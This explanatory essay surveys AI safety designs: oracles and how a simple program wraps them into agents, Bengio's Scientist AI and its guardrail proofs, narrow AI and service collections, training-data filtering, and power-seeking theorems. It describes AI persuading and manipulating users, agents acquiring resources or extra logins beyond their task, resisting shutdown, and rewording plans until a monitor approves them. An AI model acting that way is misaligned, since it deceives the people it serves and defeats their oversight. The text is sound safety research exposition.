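In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. The effects faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

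These experiments measured what the models could do when researchers told them what to argue for. They give no evidence about whether a system with its own aim would try to persuade anyone. The participants were paid volunteers with at most a pound at stake and no reason to guard against the person or program they were talking to. An employee who knows that an oracle may be trying to manipulate them, can ask a colleague, and would lose their job for handing over a password is probably much harder to persuade. The study still weakens the case for relying on the reader as a safeguard, because fifteen minutes of plain text produced a large shift in people's beliefs, and an oracle's operators may read its answers every day for years.

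### Answers that people cannot check

Even a reader who cannot be manipulated may be unable to judge an answer. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommending a pawn move. The full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no player could read. Similarly, if an oracle recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure a cancer, biologists might not be able to confirm even the protein's shape by reasoning. They would have to trust the answer or act on it to find out whether it was right.

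Requiring answers that people can understand brings back the problem of how the system chooses its explanations, because an explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. This requirement also rules out some of the most useful answers.

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. Hardly anyone could work out a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube, but anyone can check one by making the moves. A timetable for 40 doctors might take days to devise, but a simple program can confirm in a second that it gives nobody two shifts at once. A clinic can use an oracle that it doesn't trust at all for questions like these. However, the check covers only the rules somebody thought to include, so a timetable can pass and still leave the least experienced doctor alone on the busiest night.

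Long plans are harder to assess because their steps depend on one another. A hospital manager could approve each of 200 steps in a reorganisation as sensible and have no idea what they would produce together. The manager would then be carrying out the plan but deciding little about it, so most of the safety gained by leaving the action to people would be lost.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

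Software can take over the manager's part completely. Karnofsky recommended tools because a programmer can usually replace "carry out *A*" with "report *A*", but the same replacement works in reverse. All it takes is a short program around the oracle, like the one that runs the clinic's agent:

```
until the task is finished:
    ask the oracle for the best next step, given the goal and the history
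    carry out that step
    add the step and its result to the history
```

Together, the oracle and the program form an agent with whatever access the program has, even though the oracle still only answers questions and the program needs no intelligence. The clinic could turn version (a) into version (d) this way.

Neither of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs prevents this. If a low-bandwidth oracle's 16 possible answers are commands and a program carries out one every minute, the oracle issues 1,440 commands a day, and no one has examined what they might do in sequence. A counterfactual oracle still gains nothing by influencing its readers, but a program can use its forecasts to pursue a goal that the oracle does not have.

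People have obvious reasons to write such programs, mainly that waiting for a person is slow and expensive. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an online forum, adds that the tool's own advice might push them towards it. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, a plan that uses a very capable system directly will beat one that leaves everything to slower humans, so the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say this openly, because one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice has much the same effect.

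Readers of the post objected that existing tools do not behave this way. They said that a map program asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not send the driver to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop will stop. The reply was that stopping limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Each side seems right about a different kind of system. A route planner searches only among roads, so no route it finds can include a change to the planner. A general model can write about anything, including software that runs the model, and programmers routinely ask such models to write that software.

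The post's argument assumes only that there is a wide enough choice of plans and that the user follows the best one. It doesn't require the tool to want anything, although the title suggests that it does. Narrowing the choice of plans would help. A rule against plans that give the system more access would also help, provided that someone can recognise such a plan even when it is 200 steps long.

A developer that runs an oracle on its own computers can also forbid customers from connecting its answers to other software, and can look for questions that arrive every few seconds with the result of the previous step attached. If it releases the model's parameters, it can't see the questions people ask on their own copies.

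## Systems trained to predict without goals

Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles may have goals, so their designs limit what they can say or what they can gain from their answers. A system with no goals would need less of this protection, because nothing in it would favour a misleading answer over an honest one. Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the leading plan for training such a system. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched, is trying to build it.

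The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would help a patient, the world model might produce several theories of how the drug acts in the body, and the inference machine would combine their predictions into one probability, such as 70 per cent. Under the proposal, scientists could use the system to speed up their research, and developers could have it check the actions that AI agents propose. AI researchers could also use it to help build more capable systems, a job described in the proposal as particularly dangerous to give to agents.

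Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The case centres on the component that gives the probabilities, which they call the Predictor.

### Labelling claims by their source

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals in current models to two stages of training. A model first learns to continue text that people wrote, often to persuade or protect themselves, and it may learn to imitate those aims as well as the language. Developers then reward it for answers that raters approve of, so its score depends partly on how its answers affect the reader.

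Scientist AI would learn from people's writing without imitating it. Before training, software would classify every record as either a factual statement or a "communication act". Direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs count as factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. If a supplier's website claims that a software patch (a small update that repairs a fault) is safe, the training data would contain the sentence "The supplier stated on 3 March that the patch is safe". That sentence is true even if the patch is faulty. The Predictor has to estimate whether the patch is safe as part of its training.

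In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would become more likely to claim this too, whereas a model trained on labelled text would learn more about the people who claim it.

The formal paper specifies what the sorting must achieve but gives no finished method, and the boundary between facts and claims can be hard to draw. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but under the strict rule most published science would seem to enter the data as somebody's claim.

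### Training towards a Bayesian posterior

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a claim after evidence has updated an initial probability, called the prior. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of patches are safe, and that suppliers vouch for 99 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 patches, suppliers then vouch for 792 safe and 180 unsafe ones. A supplier's word therefore raises the probability that a patch is safe only from the prior of 80 per cent to a posterior of 792/972, or 81 per cent. An independent test that passes 95 per cent of safe patches and 10 per cent of unsafe ones would raise it much further, to 97 per cent, because it would pass 760 safe patches and only 20 unsafe ones.

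The Predictor would estimate the posterior probability of any statement, given all its training data. Training minimises a score that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data fix it completely, so it cannot be shaped by a preference about how people react to it. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are limited or misleading.

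Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because that would mean considering every possible explanation of the data. So a second component, the Explainer, proposes a few intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as "the patch changes how staff log in". The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it only proposes arguments, which the Predictor evaluates.

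### Ignoring the consequences of a prediction

The Predictor might gain by making its forecasts come true, like an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly on purpose.

To remove this incentive, developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data, and no part of the process may reward, rank or select a version based on the effects of its answers. This rule applies to developers' choices as well as the training score. For example, a company would break it by releasing ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because those forecasts might have come true by influencing events. Developers may record what happened after a release and include it in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

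The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. It treats a published forecast as an event in the world, and the surrounding software looks for a forecast that stays correct once people have read it. For the fictional company whose profits depended partly on its published forecast, that would be 10.5, the self-confirming figure that the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. Sometimes several forecasts would confirm themselves. For example, a bank might fail if depositors read that it will fail, and survive if they read that it will survive. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the surrounding software, not the Predictor, chooses between such forecasts. It follows written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

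The system as a whole therefore still influences events, but people can see the rule by which it does so. It also depends on the Predictor correctly judging what would happen if it gave a different answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

### Checking a software patch

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the Predictor could check an agent's work. For example, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, to interrupt an essential service or to create a new weakness. Other software then compares these estimates with limits that people set beforehand.

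They give no figures, but the formal paper's rule for releasing an answer can be adapted to the case. The rule compares the log-odds of a chosen harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. Suppose the agent works at the clinic, the harm is an hour without the appointment book, and the threshold is 1. With invented probabilities:

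| Proposal | Chance of an outage | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 0.5% | | |
| Install the patch at midday | 2% | 1.40 | Block |
| Install it overnight | 0.8% | 0.47 | Allow |

The result depends on what the clinic counts as harm. Suppose the overnight option is unavailable, and thieves have a 3 per cent chance of stealing patients' records without the patch and a 0.3 per cent chance with it. A rule that considers only outages blocks the midday installation and leaves the records exposed. If the clinic counts either an outage or a theft as harm, and the two never happen together, the risk of harm is 3.5 per cent without the patch and 2.3 per cent with it, so the rule allows the installation. Bengio and colleagues built their rule for cases where doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is often not true of security patches, and they say that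 other cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also accumulate. If the agent takes ten actions in a row, each raising the odds of an outage as much as the overnight installation does, each action passes, but the chance of an outage rises from 0.5 per cent to about 36 per cent. The formal paper acknowledges this problem and suggests dividing a total risk budget among the actions.

The problem is harder when an agent can submit many proposals. If the Predictor mistakes 1 harmful proposal in 1,000 for a safe one, and its mistakes are unrelated, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful proposals has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Rewording a plan until the check accepts it would have this effect even if the agent were not trying to deceive anyone. The formal argument does not cover questions designed to exploit the Predictor's errors. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as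 one of several safeguards, alongside limits on the agent's tools and permissions, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

### What the formal argument concludes

Training starts from random parameters and involves chance throughout, so one procedure could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. For a chosen harm, they call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail (the rule that withholds risky answers) would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores, and prove that at every stage of training

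$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the result follows almost directly from how the paper defines *C* and *R*. The difficult part is showing that their product is small, and for this the paper relies on further assumptions:

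- The labelling works, and the Predictor understands factual questions as people mean them.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results.
- Training rewards agreement with the posterior and nothing else, and includes enough questions about safety.
- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones.
- Any link between dangerous Predictors and the features that training favours is accidental and weak.

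The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the Predictor would have to approve 100 bad messages to each. If each of these 10,000 errors is made by 1 per cent of Predictors in a band, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

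The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a neural network's errors are often related. A single learned shortcut, such as rating any sympathetic message as safe, could produce all 10,000 errors together. If one Predictor in a million in some band had that shortcut, *R* would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. The paper similarly warns that its estimate could fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which many Predictors with similar scores differ. The possibility of related errors is probably the weakest point in the argument, and no calculation in the paper settles it.

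LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper gives no figure for this chance and says that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not show that *R* is small.

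The conclusion is also narrower than "safe" might suggest, because it excludes misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and interactions among several Predictors. It also excludes harm that takes only one ordinary mistaken approval, such as approving a single bad command to a chemical plant. The paper measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and a Predictor that led people into that hazard might not count as dangerous.

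### Whether goals could emerge anyway

A network might acquire a goal that nobody rewarded. It could predict accurately in nearly all cases and give false answers only when they served that goal, so its average score would barely fall.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not favor a network for reaching a goal of its own, so such a network could arise only by accident. It would have to give false answers in a consistent pattern to do serious harm, and they argue that such patterns are rare. The Explainer makes this harder still, because its statements affect the final probability and people can inspect them. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could encode beliefs that never appear in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model has learned.

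They also try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have no preference among outcomes. Roughly, its answers should stay the same if someone relabels futures that are equally likely given the past. In one example, a number moves left or right along a line, and each published forecast slightly influences the next move. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It can still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. So the definition rules out many hidden goals but not all, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to tell from a system's answers whether the system meets it.

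Another objection is that real systems will not reach the ideal the guarantees describe. This is true of accuracy, since the paper claims only that the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows. If the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, the system would be safe with enough computing power, and this result doesn't need the assumption about *C*. The inequality is supposed to cover the stages before that point, so the safety argument does not depend entirely on the limit. For the remaining errors, the paper recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. But an operator has to know roughly how far the Predictor is from the posterior to set a margin, and the paper leaves measuring that distance to future work.

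More computing power cannot make up for missing data. It brings the Predictor's predictions closer to what the data imply, which improves them only to the extent that the data are adequate.

### Building an agent from the Predictor

Like an oracle, the Predictor can become part of an agent if a program carries out whichever action the Predictor rates most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees do not prevent this, and they expect developers to do it. But they argue that the goal would then be in program code that people can read and audit, whereas the goals of current agents may be hidden in their parameters.

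That is an advantage if the program is simple. But the paper also allows the program to consult an ordinary, untrusted AI agent. The plans would then come from a model with whatever goals it had learned, and safety would depend on the Predictor recognising bad plans.

To explain what people write, the Predictor has to know what they are likely to write. The paper argues that someone could recover an ordinary text generator from it by asking how probable each possible next word is, and presents this as evidence that the design loses no capability. But a person with unrestricted access could use the same method to recreate the imitation of human writing that the design tries to avoid.

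Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to let the public ask only factual questions. Members of the public could not ask what a particular kind of agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has mainly published theory and design work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is working on the system and evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they report no results. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. As of October 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a trained Predictor, so there is no experimental evidence yet that the method produces accurate forecasts or prevents goals from forming.

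The formal paper suggests tests that do not require a finished system. Researchers could ask a model whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would assert it, then check that the answers differ where they should. They could also train an existing language model further, using labelled data and the new objective, and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. This would be cheaper than the full design, in which the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, but the resulting model might keep goals that the original had learned.

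A method that succeeds on a small model would still have to be scaled up. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero had 30 million dollars in funding and just over a dozen researchers, and Bengio hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models. He said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so every advance in agents raises the standard the Predictor has to meet.

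## Systems limited to one domain

LawZero's planned system would have broad knowledge and no goals. A developer can instead build a system that pursues a goal but is competent in only one domain. Chess programs have worked this way for decades without anyone losing control of one.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building machines that could replace people, rates AI systems on their autonomy, generality and intelligence (how well they do their tasks). It defines full AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as a system that has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. The essay argues that systems high in all three are the hardest to control, and that a system lacking even one is much easier to control.

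| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The hypothetical car is the most useful row for judging generality because it is high in both of the other properties. It could still kill a pedestrian, but it could hardly escape human control, because that would take many different skills. A system would have to recognise that its operators meant to stop it, find other computers to run on, pay for them and deceive anyone who asked questions. The physicist Max Tegmark, who uses the same scheme, makes a similar point with two colleagues in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025).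 They argue that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, and that narrow systems may be easier for people to understand and verify.

Aguirre's scheme overlaps only partly with Bengio and colleagues' three pillars. It splits their "intelligence" pillar into depth and breadth, but has no separate category for access or goals. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, gives an auction bidding bot as an example of a system that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Such a bot would get the same three ratings whether it could spend 50 euros or empty the company's account.

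The chapter treats systems with only one of the properties as the least problematic. It describes those with two as more useful but riskier, and as requiring major efforts to manage. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit full AGI.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed using a large collection of separate services to do everything a general system could. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task, although no single system would do everything.

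Drexler's case for safety depends on what developers optimise. If they optimise a translation service for quality and efficiency, any computation it used to acquire money or prevent its own shutdown would make it slower without improving its translations. Optimisation would therefore penalise such instrumental goals. Drexler thought the organisations using the services might still pursue them.

His translator is narrow in a different sense from a chess program. It would perform only one task, but he thought it would translate better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so it would contain knowledge of nearly everything. Language models have since gone further, and one model now translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes software, depending on the request. A company that uses such a model only for translation limits the model's task but not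 its abilities, so anyone who can send the model a different request can use its other abilities.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler, thought it faced a dilemma. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

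He argued in part that many tasks are hard to divide between services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. If many services need the same abilities, it would probably be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

Ngo also pointed out that something has to combine the services. Suppose the clinic buys three narrow services, which read messages, edit the appointment book and pay refunds, and an overseer that decides which to call. Together, the four can do whatever version (d) can. An overseer for any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use the services to pursue that goal.

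Testing the services separately would reveal little about what they can do together. With 20 services, an overseer can choose among $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, different sequences of ten calls, and separate tests would cover almost none of them.

Drexler answers that a group of agents does not generally behave like one agent with one goal, because its members can compete with and criticise one another. This seems right for a group in which no member directs the others, but less convincing for a group with an overseer. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a less restricted one. Aguirre's chapter proposes combining components in ways that people can monitor and understand. Ngo expected this requirement to reduce performance substantially, because systems that learn their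 own internal connections already outperformed those whose connections people had designed.

Even so, Ngo thought that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. Drexler's topics for further study included the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services.

### A chess engine, a protein predictor and a drug designer

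A chess engine is a clear example of a safe narrow system. It plays better than any person and has the goal of winning, but it can only choose among legal moves, none of which can switch off a computer or transfer money. Making the engine stronger only makes it better at finding chess moves. Go programs are limited in the same way. Bengio and colleagues note that the game's nine rules fit on one page of code, and that AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from them.

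The result depends on the system being narrow rather than on the task being chess. The engine has no representation of files, but a general agent told to win a game on an ordinary computer could have options besides playing moves, such as editing the file that records the position.

Chess is an easy test in one respect, because chess knowledge is harmless and the worst most people could do with a chess engine is cheat in a tournament.

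AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of building blocks, is a harder test. It takes no actions and has no goal that money or computers would serve, so the risk of losing control of it is close to zero. But a predicted shape could help someone studying a poison as well as someone developing a medicine. The help is modest in both cases, because the user still has to do all the other work.

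Drug design shows the problem with misuse more plainly. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that they had redirected a drug-design model to propose toxic molecules. The model stayed within its original domain, gained no autonomy and remained under its users' control. It produced only designs on a computer, and anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still need materials, equipment and skills that the model does not supply.

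Such help still matters because an attacker would otherwise need other people. According to *Engineering the future*, someone who wants new chemical weapons today has to find and pay a team of chemists, and then persuade them to do something plainly illegal and unethical. If a tool can do some of the chemists' work, the attacker has to approach fewer people who might refuse or call the police.

Restricting a system to one domain reduces the risk of loss of control more than the risk of misuse. Suppose an attack takes five kinds of expertise. A system acting alone needs all five, so one that has a single kind cannot carry out the attack. But a person who already has four needs only the fifth, and a narrow system can supply it as well as a general one can. The restriction offers some protection against people who know less, because someone with only one of the five kinds would get much more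 help from a general system.

Even the protection against loss of control depends on the domain. A system that was competent only at breaking into computers could use that skill to gain access to money, messages and other machines. A system that could only persuade people might still get them to do what it can't do itself. A developer has to consider whether the system's skill would let it obtain what it lacks, as well as how small the domain is.

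Bengio and colleagues say that people might operate a narrow agent safely if its limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They also suggest limiting its actions to its domain, such as driving a car or operating a robot for drug discovery, and having Scientist AI check what it proposes. Their warning about collusion still applies.

### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

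A developer could try to make a narrow system by training it only on examples of the task. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on an artificial puzzle. A small neural network receives 64 random ones and zeros and four switches, each assigned to a different group of four digits. If only one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's four digits contain an odd or even number of ones. If all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 digits together.

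Of 40 networks trained on the four small tasks and the large one, each from a different random start, 27 learned the large task within 2 billion examples. Those 27 usually needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the large task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The large task is hard because partial knowledge of it doesn't improve a network's score. A network that takes account of 15 of the 16 digits is still right only half the time, since the missing digit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks trained on all five tasks first learn the answer for each group of four, then combine the four answers. In support of this, networks with two layers of internal calculation, which could do the combining in the second layer, learned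 the large task much faster than networks with one.

One possible reason general models do so well at specialised work is that some narrow skills may depend on simpler ones that rarely appear in narrow data. A system trained only on messages asking to move appointments, for instance, might see too few examples to learn how calendars work.

However, Michaud and colleagues describe their puzzle as fairly contrived and say it isn't clear how strong the effect is on real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail completely on a task that broad training makes learnable, but it doesn't show how often this happens outside a puzzle.

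### Cutting a general system down

Where broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general system and then remove most of its skills. If each skill had its own neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a network, the developer could simply delete the neurons for unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of puzzles. They measured how much each neuron affected performance on one family, then deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least.

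The two sets of skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without destroying the wanted skill, a little further training often brought back some of the unwanted one. The entanglement varied between networks, and in some networks deletion removed the unwanted skill for good.

They got better results by preparing the network before deleting anything. They trained it further on the wanted puzzle while adding a penalty to its score:

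$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here *g* is the group of one neuron's parameters, and $\theta_i$ is a single parameter in that group. Each neuron adds to the penalty according to the overall size of its parameters. If a neuron helps little with the wanted puzzle, its penalty outweighs its benefit, so training shrinks all its parameters towards zero together. In the network the paper illustrates, Michaud and colleagues could then delete more neurons, and a little retraining did not bring back the unwanted skill.

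They also compared ways of making small specialised systems for recognising handwritten digits and for language. They tentatively found that deleting parts of a large network worked better than either training a small one from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs. Bengio and colleagues mention distillation as one of the routes to narrow AI.

Because of entanglement, a specialised model may keep traces of skills its developer meant to remove. A model can fail every question about a subject and still relearn it unusually quickly. Testers therefore need to try retraining the model on that subject as well as questioning it, especially if the developer plans to release the parameters.

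### Filtering the training data

Developers who need a general model can instead keep one dangerous subject out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing text about biological hazards from the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. They then measured how well the model resisted further training meant to teach it the removed material, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can attempt such training. It was more than ten times as resistant as models protected by safeguards added after pretraining.

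A likely reason is that later safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that the parameters still contain. After filtering, an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, not just uncover what is already there. Casper and colleagues observed in 2025 that even the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject withstood only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker.

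By mid-2026, many researchers considered filtering training data the safeguard that is hardest to strip from an open-weight model. They still did not know which kinds of capabilities it works for, or how to do it accurately on the enormous text collections developers use. Experiments are slow and expensive because testing a filter properly means training a model from scratch.

Accurate filtering is difficult because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose that 100,000 documents in a collection of 1 billion are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them leaves 1,000. If it also removes 1 per cent of the harmless documents, or about 10 million, then about 99 per cent of what it removes is harmless. This loss may not matter much overall, but a filter for biological hazards will make most of its mistakes in biology and medicine, so a model for doctors could lose much more than 1 per cent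 of what it needs.

Filtering probably works best for knowledge that appears in a limited number of recognisable documents. It would work poorly for persuasion, because people persuade one another in novels, advertisements, letters and court records, and a model trained on none of these could barely write.

Filtering also cannot control what a model reads after training. A filtered model with a search tool might look up the missing text. Its developer would need to limit that access too, but cannot do so for copies that other people run.

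### What narrowness costs

Narrow systems can perform worse than general ones, though how much worse depends on the domain. Michaud and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any domain were general ones. The best systems for mathematics and programming, for example, could also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Most specialised models were general models with extra training, although there were exceptions. Aguirre's 2025 chapter describes some of the most capable systems for speech, images, scientific prediction and games as much narrower than general models, and superhuman at their tasks.

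These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Mathematics and programming draw on reading and reasoning, which a model can practise on text from almost any field. Recognising speech or predicting a protein's shape relies more on data specific to the task, and text about recipes or Roman history adds little. Both accounts are general observations, not direct comparisons, so a clinic can't use them to work out how many more mistakes a specialised system would make with its messages.

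Narrowness can also make a system less safe in ordinary use. *Engineering the future* acknowledges that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases because they are narrow. In the earlier example of the patient who asks to move an appointment and mentions chest pain, a system trained only to handle appointments would find another date, whereas a model with some medical knowledge might recognise an emergency. The clinic could keep the narrow system and have it pass any unusual message to staff. If the system handled 10,000 messages a year and passed on 5 per cent, staff would have to read 500, each soon enough to help a patient who needed an ambulance.

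## How the scope of a goal shapes a system's behaviour

Limiting the clinic's system to appointments restricts what it knows and can do, but not how far it will go to achieve its goal. The goal "Offer this patient another time" is very narrow, since it concerns one patient and ends when she has a slot. But if the agent's score depends only on whether she gets one, wide-ranging action can still improve that score. Offering Friday at ten might succeed 95 per cent of the time. The agent could raise that figure a little by holding three slots in case she refuses the first, moving another patient, or getting a second login in case the first one fails.

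Turner, Smith and colleagues recall a more extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He imagined an agent that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment, even though a proof would fit in a stack of paper. Capping the agent's score doesn't remove the problem. The score is already capped, since the conjecture is either proved or not, and more computers still raise the chance of reaching the cap.

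Making a goal urgent can lead a system to use modest methods. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. But urgency has this effect only when modest methods are faster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that had to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours because this was the fastest way to run the trials.

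### Instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in 2012. Whether an agent's goal is to make paperclips or to cure a disease, it is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation. It is also more likely to succeed if it keeps its present goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology or acquires more resources. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

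The argument has two steps, and the second, from what would be useful to have to what is worth pursuing, is weaker. Gallow points out that a billion euros would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because of what they would have to give up in the attempt. An agent that can gain access easily, for example by using a password in a file it has already opened, has more reason to try than one that would have to spend months on the attempt.

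### Why keeping options open often pays

A small case shows where the pull comes from. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome. The right door leads to a hall with three more doors, each with its own outcome. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, and only the final outcome counts. The highest reward is equally likely to land on any of the four, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes behind the right door, the probability is

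$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is about 91 per cent for 10 outcomes and 99 per cent for 100.

The left door can stand for shutdown and the right door for staying in operation. An agent that can only edit an appointment book can reach few outcomes through the right door. It can reach many more if it also has a payment account, an e-mail address and the ability to rent computers. In this model, wider access strengthens the agent's tendency to keep its options open, even if its goal stays the same.

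Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that does not assume independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward falls behind the left door in 6 of these and behind the right door in 18, which is 3/4 again. Their theorem also covers environments with many steps. Its main condition is that one choice must make available a relabelled copy of everything the other does, and possibly more. When this holds, for any reward function, at least as many of its reassignments favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

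In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one fixed "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a position with one outcome left has a power of 1/2, one with two outcomes 2/3, and one with three 3/4. Still, the option with more power is not always better. Suppose a long road reaches three towns and a short road reaches two of them. The long road offers more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is worth taking only if the town that the short road misses is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. *On Avoiding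 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains an example with these figures.

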